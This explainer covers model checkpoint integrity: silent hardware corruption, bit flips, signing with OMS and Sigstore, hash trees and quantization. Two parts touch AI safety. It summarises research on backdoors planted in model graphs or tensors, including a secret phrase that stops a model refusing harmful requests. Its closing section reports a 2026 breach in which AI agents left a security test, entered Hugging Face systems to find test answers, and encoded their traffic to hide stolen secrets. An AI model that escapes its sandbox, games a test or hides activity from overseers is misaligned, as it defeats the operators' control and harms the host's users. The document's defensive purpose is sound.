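Redundancy protects existing bytes, but it can't correct a number that the processor computed incorrectly. Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces or stores a wrong value without reporting an error. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) explains that memory error correction cannot detect mistakes in the calculation itself. Values can also change in memory after an auditor has verified a file, because error correction sometimes misses a flipped bit.

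Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied how such errors affect a language model. A cloud provider gave them access to 15 machines that had failed its tests for silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both, using software that fixed the order of every operation. Healthy machines produced identical results under these conditions, so any difference within a pair came from the faulty hardware.

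Because errors build up as training continues, Ma and colleagues first looked at single calculations. They compared the faulty machine's output from each part of the network with the correct values, then overwrote it with those values before continuing. Twelve of the 15 machines made errors in this test. On eight of them, fewer than one value in 100,000 was wrong on average, but on the worst machine 2.9% of values were wrong for one type of calculation. Some wrong values were off by a factor of more than a hundred.

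They then compared gradients, the values the training algorithm uses to update each weight. This time they let the errors build up within a step and copied the healthy machine's weights across only at the end. The error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient, measured by L2 distance.

Finally, they let the faulty machines train without any correction. The loss stayed almost identical to that of the healthy machines, but the weights kept drifting apart. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, after which its weights quickly diverged from the healthy ones. Most of the faulty machines drifted at similar rates, even though some made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error mainly starts the divergence by slightly changing the course of training, and ordinary training then widens the gap.

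A checkpoint from such a run differs from what correct hardware would have produced, but it may work just as well. Neither a hash nor a performance test would reveal the difference. Such hardware errors could also be another reason why a rerun such as Li's with Pythia may not reproduce a published checkpoint bit for bit.

Some errors do ruin a model. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on several question-answering tasks. On one task, the model trained on the healthy machine answered 90.79% of the test questions correctly. On one faulty machine, the loss jumped shortly before training ended, and the finished model scored 0%. On two others, the loss jumped mid-run, but training recovered and the final models worked normally. Whether a saved checkpoint is usable can therefore depend on how soon after an error the developer saves it.

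Each of these models ran entirely on one faulty machine, so the effects are easier to see than in a cluster with one bad machine among thousands. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, which also used real faulty hardware, found that the damage depends strongly on how stable the training run is. Very large errors are hard to overlook. When *TrainSDC* (2026) deliberately corrupted 100,000 values, training without protection diverged.

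### Damaged checkpoints in training clusters

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training stopped 466 times in 54 days, including 419 unexpected interruptions. Meta attributed six of these to silent data corruption, according to Ma and colleagues, but that figure includes only errors that interrupted the job. Ma and colleagues also cite Google's estimate of one such event every week or two while it trained its Gemini models.

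Most errors from faulty processors may not cause a visible failure. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, describe a detector that ran inside training jobs at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, for 35 million GPU-hours. It looked for suspicious results during training and confirmed errors by comparing two runs of the same calculation bit for bit. It found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, and only three of the incidents had caused a visible failure. That is about one incident per two million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs. As ByteDance removed the faulty GPUs, incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second.

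*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by another team with members from ByteDance, describes a case in which engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss spiked in at least six of them, at different steps, while other runs went normally. A software bug would usually cause a spike at the same step each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware and eventually confirmed a defective GPU. In cases like this, training can continue and keep saving corrupted checkpoints.

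Rare errors affect more checkpoints because they take longer to notice. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a fault that shows up in the loss about once in 100 steps affects roughly one checkpoint, while one that shows up once in 10,000 steps affects ten or more. Monitoring the loss is also unreliable. When they injected faults, it identified only 16% of the affected GPUs, on average 127 steps after the error.

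Testing the GPUs beforehand also misses many faults. At ByteDance, standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs, and about 40% of the faults appeared around a year after the GPUs went into service. If a GPU proves faulty, an auditor who knows which machines took part in a run can flag every checkpoint saved since that GPU joined the run. To find the first bad checkpoint, the developer can repeat the training steps from an earlier one on healthy machines and compare the results bit for bit with the saved checkpoints. This requires the original data order and settings, and software that gives the same result every time.

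Some developers try to catch errors before saving a checkpoint. A large training run usually keeps several replicas of the model, which should have identical weights after every step, so the software can hash each replica's weights and compare the hashes. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) calls hash checks important for preventing failures in large runs. It mentions one machine whose wrong arithmetic pushed the size of the gradient to about a million.

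However, comparing replicas can miss an error in a gradient, because the replicas combine their gradients before they update their weights. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that the error can spread to all replicas this way, so their weights are wrong but still match.

### One flipped bit in a bfloat16 weight

If an error happened before anyone hashed the checkpoint, an auditor has to look for it in the stored values. How easy the error is to see depends on which bit changed.

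Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a format with 16 bits per number: one for the sign, eight for the exponent *E* and seven for the mantissa *M*. Apart from special cases such as zero and infinity, the value is

± 2^(*E* − 127) × (1 + *M*/128).

The closest that bfloat16 comes to 0.01 is with an exponent of 01111000 (120) and a mantissa of 0100100 (36). This gives 2⁻⁷ × 1.28125, or about 0.01001. Flipping a single bit changes it as follows:

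| Flipped bit | What changes | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | *E* goes from 120 to 248 | 3.4 × 10³⁶ |
| Second exponent bit | *E* goes from 120 to 56 | 5.4 × 10⁻²² |
| Lowest exponent bit | *E* goes from 120 to 121 | 0.02002 |
| Sign bit | Positive becomes negative | −0.01001 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | *M* goes from 36 to 37 | 0.01007, a change of 0.6% |

Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in a similar way while training a small model. Only flips in the exponent, not the mantissa or sign, had a measurable effect, and flips in the three highest exponent bits produced NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation). The researchers changed the inputs to calculations rather than stored weights, so their results are only a rough guide to damaged files.

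### What numerical checks can find

*Silent data corruption*, a page of practical advice, recommends looking for NaN and infinity in the weights, and for sudden jumps in the loss. An auditor of stored files can add three more checks: the range of values in each tensor, the norm of each tensor, and a comparison with the checkpoints before and after. For the weight of 0.01, the results are:

| Check | Top exponent bit flipped | Lowest mantissa bit flipped |
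|---|---|---|
| NaN or infinity | Missed | Missed |
| Range of values | Caught | Missed |
| Norm per tensor | Caught | Missed |
| Adjacent checkpoints | Caught | Missed |
| Short loss test | Usually caught | Missed |

The value in the first row, 3.4 × 10³⁶, is absurdly large for a weight but still finite, because bfloat16 goes up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The format reserves *E* = 255 for infinity and NaN. Flipping the top exponent bit produces 255 only if *E* was 127, meaning the weight's magnitude was between 1 and 2. For smaller weights, an auditor needs the range check, which compares the largest value in a tensor with a limit or with those in similar tensors elsewhere in the model.

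The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For a tensor of 4,096 × 4,096 weights of about 0.01 each, the norm is about 41. A single weight of 3.4 × 10³⁶ dominates the sum, while the mantissa flip changes the norm by less than one part in a billion. A flipped sign doesn't change the norm, because squaring removes the sign.

Comparing neighbouring checkpoints does not reveal the mantissa flip, because the flip moves the weight by only about 0.00006 and training itself changes the weights by more. In the largest model that Altenbernd and colleagues trained, the learning rate peaked at 0.0002, and their optimizer can move a weight by roughly that much in a single step.

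A huge weight usually makes the model's output meaningless, which shows up in the loss test. But the test can miss a huge weight in the input embedding table, which holds a separate row of weights for each token, if the token whose row contains that weight never occurs in the test passages.

If a bit flip in the mantissa changes one weight among billions by 0.6%, only a hash taken before the flip or an intact copy of the checkpoint would reveal it. Such a small change is very unlikely to matter to anyone who uses the model.

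Disk errors often damage more than one bit. A 4 KB block holds 2,048 bfloat16 weights. If random bytes replace it, about eight of those weights will be NaN or infinity, because one of the 256 exponent values encodes them, and nearly half will be larger than 16 in magnitude. Both the first check and the range check would almost certainly catch this. But if the disk kept a block from an earlier checkpoint of the same model, all the values will look plausible. An auditor could find the old block by comparing the two checkpoints and looking for a long run of identical weights in a tensor where most other weights changed.

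Adjacent checkpoints can also help show when the damage occurred. Suppose a weight is about 0.01 at step 4,000, 0.16 at step 5,000 and 0.01 again at step 6,000. The fault probably arose while the middle checkpoint was being saved or stored, because training would otherwise have continued from 0.16. If the weight is still close to 0.16 at step 6,000, the change happened during training and may be either an error or something the model learned.

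## How signed model releases are verified

By signing a model at release, a developer gives auditors hashes that they can trust when they look for later changes.

One tool for this comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer lead its Model Signing project and released version 1.0 in April 2025. In June they published the signature format as a separate specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which other software can implement. NVIDIA signs the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue this way, and IBM uses the same tool for its Granite language models.

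### Signing a release and checking it

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that covers all of a model's files with one signature. The publisher's software hashes the files, lists the hashes in a manifest, signs the manifest, and saves the manifest and signature in a separate file called a detached bundle.

The user's software then works in the other direction:

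1. Check that the signature fits the manifest and belongs to the expected signer.
2. Hash each downloaded file.
3. Compare the names and hashes with the manifest, and reject the model if a file is missing or its hash differs.

The bundle is a separate file, so signing does not change the model's own files. A publisher can therefore sign weights in any format and can add a signature to a release that people already use.

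NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* gives the commands for checking a model from the catalogue. The user downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then runs the OpenSSF tool, which prints "Verification succeeded" if everything matches. All three downloads come from NVIDIA's service, so an intruder who controlled it could replace them together, and a first-time user would not notice. The check would fail for a user who ran it with a certificate saved from an earlier download.

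IBM tells Granite users to make sure they have downloaded the actual weight files before verifying a model's signature. The model's Git repository may contain only small placeholders until the user fetches the large files, and a placeholder's hash won't match. IBM's verification command skips Git's own records and one Git settings file. The signature check doesn't cover skipped files, so a user who adds a file to the skip list to get rid of an error also stops checking that file. IBM calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change.

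### What keys, certificates and the public log prove

All these methods show whether the files match the manifest. They differ in what they prove about the signer.

The simplest method uses a secret that the publisher and the user share. Dhekne (2026) tested this in *Modelstamp* with a small Python library that records a saved model's hash and checks it before loading. Anyone who can check a record can also forge one, because both tasks need the same secret. As expected, a forgery made with the secret passed the check in Dhekne's tests.

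OMS uses key pairs, so users can check a signature without being able to forge one. But a public key alone has no name attached, so users need a reliable way to find out whose it is. A certificate adds a name, but the name is only the publisher's claim unless an outside authority issued the certificate and confirmed who owns the key.

With Sigstore, a free signing service, publishers don't have to guard signing keys for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this works for models. A developer or the training software logs in through an identity provider and receives a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log. The publisher ships the model with proof that the log contains the entry, so users can still check the signature after the certificate expires.

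| Method | What the user needs | What a valid signature proves |
|---|---|---|
| Shared secret | The secret | Someone with the secret made the record |
| Bare key pair | The right public key | Someone with the private key signed |
| Certificate from an authority | The authority's own certificate | Someone signed with a key that the authority had tied to that name |
| Sigstore | The expected identity and identity provider | Someone logged in under that identity signed, and the log has an entry for it |

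The log also protects the publisher. If a rogue employee signs a model in the company's name, the signature is valid, but the company can find the entry and disown it, provided somebody is watching the log. OMS also allows private Sigstore installations, whose logs outsiders may not be able to read.

The log doesn't show where a user's copy came from. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that if a publisher uploads the same signed file to two sites, the signatures are identical. This doesn't affect whether the bytes are right, but an investigator who wants to know which site distributed a file needs other evidence.

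A valid signature from the right publisher can belong to the wrong model. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) proposes signature checks for KServe, a platform for running models on server clusters, and notes that any model the accepted identity has ever signed will pass. An attacker who controls the storage could therefore bring back an older version with a known flaw, or substitute another model by the same publisher. To prevent this, the user's software has to check for the expected model name and version as well as the signer. It also has to treat a missing signature as a failure, because an attacker can delete the signature.

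### When the publisher signs

In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) recommend signing a model during training and checking the signature whenever the model is later used, including when a developer builds another model on it. They point out that public model hosts don't show whether an upload matches what the developer trained.

NVIDIA signs its models just before publication. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and data, that signs models automatically during upload. Automatic signing is convenient for authors, but a model damaged before the upload is signed with the damage and still passes verification.

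The signer may also be someone other than the developer. NVIDIA's example of a catalogue page with a "Signed" badge is for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. Verifying the signature with NVIDIA's certificate shows that the user has the copy NVIDIA published, but not whether that copy matches Meta's original.

### How long checking takes

Verification spends most of its time reading and hashing the files. In Dhekne's tests, checking a 10 MiB file took 0.032 seconds and checking a 1 GiB file took 3.334 seconds, or about 307 MiB per second for the 1 GiB file. At that speed, a 140 GB model would take about seven minutes, and the 875 GB of safetensors files for Pythia's 2.8B model would take about 45 minutes.

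A slow disk can make hashing take much longer. Kliukovkin downloaded 140 GB of test data in 2,220 seconds and compared two ways of hashing it. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to the download time. Hashing it afterwards added 53%, almost 20 minutes, because the computer had to read everything from disk again. That second pass ran at about 118 MB per second, close to the disk's limit of 131 MB per second, so a faster hashing program would hardly have helped.

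Checking the hashes of a new download adds almost no time if the software computes them as the data arrives, but an auditor of an existing archive has to read every file in full.

Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, propose hashing models on GPUs. They say a CPU needs several minutes for a 100 GB model and that GPUs could cut signing from minutes to seconds. They also claim a GPU could take less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which would mean hashing more than 1,000 GB per second. They give a GPU's memory speed as 1,000 GB per second or more. Even if a GPU can hash this fast, the speed applies only to data already in its memory. In a setup like Kliukovkin's, the GPU would spend nearly all its time waiting for the disk.

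### Checking part of a model with a hash tree

An OMS manifest has a hash for each file, so a user can check one shard without hashing the others. Checking a smaller part, such as one layer, requires more hashes. A hash tree provides them without making the signed record longer.

Suppose a file has four chunks, A, B, C and D. The publisher builds the tree as follows:

1. Hash each chunk separately.
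2. Join the hashes of A and B and hash the result, which gives AB. Do the same for C and D, which gives CD.
3. Join AB and CD and hash the result. This last hash is the root, and the publisher signs it.

A user who has downloaded only chunk C also needs the hash of D and the combined hash AB from the publisher. The user hashes C, combines the result with the hash of D to get CD, and combines CD with AB to get the root. If this root matches the signed root, C is correct. The two extra hashes don't need their own signatures, because a wrong value in either would give a different root.

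Doubling the number of chunks in a hash tree adds only one hash to the proof for each chunk. A 140 GB model split into 1 MB chunks has 140,000 chunks, and checking one of them takes at most 18 extra hashes, or 576 bytes. GPUs can hash many chunks at the same time, whereas ordinary SHA-256 has to work through a file in order. If fine-tuning changes one layer, the developer only has to rehash that layer's chunks and recompute the hashes above them.

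Such a proof covers only the chunks the user checks. If an intruder has changed one chunk out of 140,000, a user who checks 1,400 at random has a 1% chance of finding it. For this reason, Liu and Tsai prefer a full check to spot checks in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026).

### What the signature has to cover

*ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) shows that a user who checks only the weights can miss tampering. Some model formats, such as ONNX, also store the computation graph, which sets out the operations the model performs and their order. Schulz and colleagues altered this graph in two small language models so that a secret phrase stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. They did not change the trained weights, so a hash of the weights still matched. The altered models ran only 1.2% slower and otherwise behaved normally.

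A hash of the weights alone is therefore the wrong choice here, although it works well for finding duplicates among Pythia's checkpoints. Schulz and colleagues recommend hashing or signing the whole graph. An OMS signature covers the graph if the manifest includes every file, because one of those files contains it.

Chat templates and settings need the same protection as the weights. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, and people edit templates and metadata afterwards. The attack studied in that paper depends on these files being unsigned, so signing and checking the entire release would stop it.

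Checking most of the weights isn't enough either. In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion weights, by changing six tensors that hold 0.019% of the model's weights. These tensors are in a memory component that looks up stored values for short sequences of tokens. The main network and the large lookup table stayed the same, so hashing either of them would not have detected the change.

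They then tested a program that checks a full checkpoint against a signed manifest. It accepted the original and rejected the altered version, flagging exactly the six changed tensors. Any correct hash check should detect such a change, so the test mainly confirms that the program works on a model of this size. But Fogel and colleagues describe a manifest with one hash per shard, which on its own could identify only the affected shards. To identify the changed tensors, a program also needs a hash for each tensor or a clean copy of the checkpoint.

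They also list what such a check cannot detect:

- a model that was already malicious when the publisher signed it
- a break-in at the system that builds or signs the model
- a change to the model in memory after the check

In the first two cases the manifest matches the malicious files, so an auditor would have to look for the backdoor in the weights.

### Between the check and the loading

A check protects the user only if the software then loads the same files that were checked. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, did not always do this. It has a setting that should block unreviewed code from a model's repository, but in 2026 researchers at the security company Zafran Labs reported three ways around it. According to The Hacker News, the library downloaded a model in two stages and applied its safety check only to the first, so the second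 could bring in unchecked code. The developers fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0, released in early May.

A signature check can fail in the same way as the check in Diffusers, which did not involve signatures. If a program verifies one download and then fetches the model again, the publisher or an intruder may have changed the files in between. It is safer to download once, verify the local copy and load that copy. Requesting files by their hash (content addressing) also prevents an unnoticed change between two downloads.

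Files can change on the user's own machine too. In Kliukovkin's design for KServe, which was still under review when he described it, a program verifies the model once, before the model server starts. Other programs that share the storage could alter the files after that, and if only the server restarts, it rereads them without a new check. Spoczynski and Melara see a similar gap when a computer verifies weights in ordinary memory and then copies them to a GPU. Hashing the weights on the GPU would narrow that gap, but their full design depends on Intel hardware features that they describe as future capabilities.

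### Quantized copies of signed models

Many people run quantized versions of a model, which need less memory, instead of the files that the original developer signed. These versions often come from someone else. Hugging Face (2026) reports that individuals and small groups who convert and redistribute models now shape much of what typical users can run.

Liu and Tsai point out that a signature from the person who made a quantized file proves where the file came from, but not that it is a faithful conversion of the original model. Someone who plants a backdoor during quantization can also sign the result. To confirm that the file is a faithful conversion, a user has to repeat the conversion and get the same bytes.

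Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained suitable files. None of the 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion, because neither the file nor the model card contained a full account of how the publisher had compiled the conversion software. GGUF has no standard field for this information, which partly explains the result. The files may still be reproducible despite the missing information.

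In fact, Liu and Tsai reproduced several. They took eight quantized files by one publisher and tried to recreate them from the model cards and the published source files. Only one matched. They then made two changes:

- They used the exact precision of each tensor, which they read from the finished file. The model card gave only a general label.
- They turned off a compiler setting that affects rounding. With the setting on, some processors calculate *a* × *b* + *c* in one step and round once. Without it, they round after the multiplication and again after the addition. The tiny difference can change which values the software stores.

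After that, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on one common type of processor, and five did on another. Turning the setting off had almost no effect on quality in the one model they tested. Liu and Tsai could not exactly recreate another input, the statistics that the publisher had collected by running the model on sample text. When they recomputed these for one model from the same text, the result differed slightly, and using it changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Publishers therefore have to release the statistics file and include its hash in the signed record.

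If an exact match isn't possible, the user has to judge whether the differences have an innocent cause. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, changing only the compiler setting altered 0.22% of the weights. Liu and Tsai estimate that up to about two million small edits could go unnoticed among such differences if the user doesn't know which build the publisher used. They also made a few targeted edits that their statistical tests missed and that caused the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

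One proposal is for whoever quantizes a model to sign a list of all the inputs, so that other people can repeat the conversion and publish whether it matches. An exact match doesn't prove that the original model is safe, because an attacker can prepare full-precision weights that misbehave only after quantization. An honest conversion of those weights will reproduce the attack.

### How many models have signatures

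There appears to be no 2026 count of signed public models. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) studied signing on Hugging Face and three software registries, but it came out before the first stable version of the OpenSSF tool.

Indirect evidence suggests that full protection is uncommon. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* describes whole-release signing as rare on open model hosts. Kliukovkin cites NVIDIA as an example of publishers adopting signing, but says that enforcing signatures when a server downloads a model is still a manual task. Some signed models therefore probably run without anyone having checked their signatures.

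### Signing an old archive

Checkpoints from before 2025 generally have no signature of this kind. Their owners can add one now, but a signature added in October 2026 only establishes what the files contained then. Dhekne states that Modelstamp likewise assumes the model is trustworthy when the software records its hash, so a model that is already malicious at that point will pass every later check.

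If EleutherAI signed the faulty `pythia-2.8b` repository without repairing it, the mislabelled branches would pass verification, and users might trust the labels more because of the signature. An archive should therefore check for duplicate hashes, impossible values and wrong step numbers before signing. Every later repair will need a new signature and an explanation of why the old one no longer matches.

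Older records can extend the guarantee to earlier dates. If a repository's history lists a SHA-256 hash for a weight file in April 2023 and the file has the same hash today, the file is the same as it was then, provided that nobody has rewritten the history. A copy that an outside researcher downloaded at the time is stronger evidence, because an intruder in the repository could not have changed it. Neither covers the period between training and upload, for which the archive needs a hash or log from the training run.

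The archive can record this evidence in a statement and sign it with the manifest. The statement should give the date of the new hashes, the older records they match and the files that have no earlier record. OMS reserves an optional section for such notes, but support for it was still planned as of June 2025. Until that support is available, an archive can save the statement as a text file in the model's folder, where the signature covers it like any other file.

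## Hugging Face after the July 2026 breach

In July 2026, agents powered by OpenAI models broke out of a security test and entered part of Hugging Face's production systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July, according to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026).

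Hugging Face hosts about three million models (ZenML, *Scaling Infrastructure for 3 Million Open-Source AI Models*), and most probably have no signature. Users may want to know whether the intruders changed the files. Hugging Face did not make most of the models, so it has to compare the files with earlier records, which the intruders may also have been able to change.

### "No evidence of tampering" and "verified clean"

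Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reports that the company found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (apps that users run on its site), whereas its own software "was verified clean". The verification covered its published packages and its container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run.

An investigator verifies software by comparing each item with a record of what it should be. The check is complete when every item has passed or failed. "No evidence" means only that a search found nothing, which is more reassuring if the search was likely to detect a change.

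Suppose there is a 1% chance that an intruder altered a model, and a search finds nothing. If the search would detect 90% of such changes, the chance drops to about 0.1%. If it would detect only 20%, the chance drops to about 0.8%. Investigators could truthfully report "no evidence" of tampering in both cases.

Hugging Face describes only one search in the disclosure, an analysis of the intruders' actions. The company used AI to go through a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the timeline and list the credentials involved. The disclosure does not mention comparing stored model files with anything. "No evidence" may therefore mean that none of the logged actions altered a model, which is useful evidence only if the log is nearly complete and the investigators could read it.

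The IT company noze summarised Hugging Face's later report in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. According to this summary, a simple scan of the logs found only 25% of the stolen secrets because the agents had encoded their traffic. Hugging Face found the other 75% only after it reproduced the encoding.

Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) merged the company's claims about its models and its software supply chain, reporting that Hugging Face had not seen evidence of tampering with either. This understates what Hugging Face said about its software in the disclosure, which still has its original wording.

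### What Hugging Face examined

Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The table combines summaries of the findings from noze and *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

| What Hugging Face examined | Reported result | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Commits, branches and build instructions for its own software | No unauthorised changes | The agents did have permission to write |
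| Published container images and packages | Hashes match the expected ones | The summaries don't explain where the expected hashes came from |
| An internal database for its dataset service | The agents read it but did not write to it | Covers only the machines examined |
| Network logs | No bulk extraction from the database | Smaller transfers remain possible |
| Public models, datasets and Spaces | Not affected | The summaries don't describe a method |

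The commits in the top row belong to the company's own software. Checking them makes it less likely that the intruders altered the programs people use to download and load models, but it does not establish that users' models are intact.

noze writes that the agents never wrote to the database, but *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* limits this finding to the "nodes" (machines) that Hugging Face examined. The narrower claim is safer because logs from some machines can't rule out a write from another.

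In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face said only that it had found no evidence of tampering with users' models. Business Standard's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*, which covers the later report, makes the stronger claim that customer models "were not affected". Neither account explains how Hugging Face checked the models, and the company does not appear to have published a method.

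In a later correction, Hugging Face said that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, but that the agents were inside its systems for only about two and a half, from 11 to 13 July. A backup from before 11 July should therefore predate any change the agents made to a stored model.

Outside specialists helped Hugging Face with its investigation, but noze notes that no independent party had confirmed the findings. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two members of the AI evaluation organisation and a contractor later spent six days at OpenAI. Their purpose was to study how the agents had behaved, not to check Hugging Face's stored models.

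The models are probably intact. The agents wanted test answers, and altering somebody else's model would not have helped them. None of the accounts above mentions an altered model either. But this conclusion depends largely on the intruders' motive, and would be much weaker after a break-in by someone who wanted to plant a backdoor.

### How the platform identifies a file

Hugging Face's platform makes a stronger check possible because it uses content addressing, which stores data under a name derived from its hash. It does this at several levels, for example with the 5.7 GB safetensors file of Pythia's 2.8B model.

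Xet, the platform's storage system for large files, cuts the file into chunks of about 64 KB on average, or roughly 87,000 for this file. It stores each chunk under its hash. If two files contain the same chunk, Xet needs to store it only once. A separate record lists the chunks of each file in order, so the software can put the file back together.

Each model is also a Git repository, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Git is a program that keeps successive versions of a set of files. The repository stores a pointer in place of each large weight file. The pointer is a short text file that gives the SHA-256 hash and size of the real file.

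Git then connects the pointer to the rest of the repository:

1. It hashes the pointer and every other file.
2. It lists the file names with their hashes and hashes the list.
3. It creates a commit, a record of one version, which contains the hash of the list, the ID of the previous commit, the author, the date and a message.
4. It hashes the commit, and the result is the commit's ID.

If someone changes one weight and updates the pointer to match, the IDs of that commit and every later commit change, because each commit contains the ID of the one before it. A commit ID therefore identifies the exact contents of every file in that version, including weights that Git does not store.

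Git normally uses SHA-1, an older algorithm than SHA-256, for commit IDs. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, but they had to construct both. To replace an honest developer's pointer without changing the commit ID, an intruder would need to make a new file that matches the SHA-1 hash of an existing one, and nobody has publicly shown how to do this.

### What an intruder would have to change

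Suppose an intruder with full access to the platform wants to alter one weight in the Pythia file and keep the change hidden. Each step fixes one mismatch and leaves another:

1. The intruder overwrites the stored chunk. The chunk no longer matches its hash, and the whole file no longer matches its SHA-256. A user who checks only the file's size will not notice.
2. The intruder stores the altered chunk under its correct hash and edits the list of chunks to include it. Every chunk now passes, but the whole file still fails.
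3. The intruder writes the new SHA-256 into the pointer, which requires a new commit. Adding it at the end leaves a visible entry in the history. Rewriting an older commit hides the entry but changes the IDs of all later ones.
4. The intruder updates any copies of the old hashes elsewhere on the platform. ZenML describes a database for metadata that is separate from the storage for the files.
5. The intruder removes the traces from access logs and backups.

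After the last step, all of the host's records agree, so a new user can't detect the change by comparing them. Completing every step takes access to several systems, and the intruder can leave traces in each. Changing only the stored bytes is far easier, but anyone who hashes the file and compares the result with the recorded hash can detect the change.

An intruder who has stolen a developer's access token can avoid most of this work by uploading the altered file as an ordinary new version. The platform computes correct hashes for the file and records the commit under the developer's name, so only the developer can say that they did not make it. In its disclosure, Hugging Face advised users to replace their tokens and review recent account activity, which could reveal such an upload.

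A gap in a repository's commit history isn't proof of tampering, because Hugging Face lets owners squash a history, replacing many old commits with one. Squashing removes the old commit IDs that an auditor would want to compare. Hugging Face's page for a dataset of its own documentation shows only two commits, with the message "Squashing commit" beside some files. The page also labels the latest commit "verified", which refers to the commit's signature, not to a check of the files.

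In March 2026, Hugging Face introduced Buckets, a type of storage for training checkpoints, logs and similar files, which it described as "mutable, non-versioned". If someone overwrites a checkpoint there, the service keeps no earlier version for comparison, so the owner needs to keep a manifest somewhere else to detect the change.

### How a host could check every model

With a backup of its Git repositories from before the break-in, a host could carry out a complete check of its versioned models:

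1. Recompute the hashes in the current repositories and compare each branch's commit ID with the one in the backup. If they match, the pointers and small files on that branch are unchanged.
2. For each branch that has changed, match the new commits with upload logs. Ask the owner about any that look doubtful.
3. Read every stored weight file and compare its SHA-256 with the pointer.

The comparison in the first step is quick because commit IDs are short. The last step takes the most computing time. At the 307 MiB per second that Dhekne measured, one computer would need about 36 days per petabyte (a million gigabytes). A thousand computers in parallel could finish a petabyte in under an hour if the storage supplied data fast enough. A large host could therefore do this, though not cheaply.

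The host could save time by hashing each shared chunk only once. It would then also have to check the lists of which chunks make up each file, because an intruder can build a wrong file out of valid chunks.

A host that completed these steps could say it had verified its stored files against the backup. The result would hold only if the intruders could not reach the backup. Some files that owners appeared to change during the break-in would remain in doubt, because hashes can't distinguish an owner's upload from one made with a stolen token, and with millions of models, some owners will not reply.

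### Copies outside the host

Users can check for changes without trusting the host's backups. Anyone who downloaded a model before 11 July can hash that copy and a fresh download, then compare both hashes with the SHA-256 in the current pointer.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All three match | The file has not changed since the earlier download |
| Only the new download differs | The stored bytes changed, or the new download is damaged |
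| Only the old copy differs | Somebody uploaded a new version or rewrote the history, or the old copy is damaged |
| Only the pointer differs | The record changed but the weights did not |

The third result usually comes from an innocent update, so the user should look for a commit that explains it. If the commit history shows no change since the earlier download, the user has good reason to contact the owner and the host.

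A mirror, another site with copies of the models, can serve the same purpose if it saved the file before the break-in. A mirror that updates automatically may have replaced its good copy with the altered one. Some mirrors only pass requests on to the original host, so they provide no independent evidence.

Users who have deleted the weights may still have useful evidence. Many programs and research papers pin a revision, which means they identify a model by commit ID instead of by name or branch. The 40-character ID depends on the hash of every weight file. If the host no longer has that commit, someone has removed or rewritten part of the history. Pythia Paths also used pinned IDs to discover which 14M and 31M models an earlier study had actually used.

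Pinning also protects against a change of owner. Unit 42 found that software may keep requesting a model by name after its owner has deleted or transferred it, and that an attacker who takes over the name can then supply a different model. The attacker's repository would not contain the pinned commit, so a request for that commit should fail.

But a pinned request alone does not prove that the files are right, because intruders who control the server can return altered files for the old ID. To rule this out, the user can clone the repository with Git, which recomputes the hashes of the pointers and commits, and then check the weights against the pointers.

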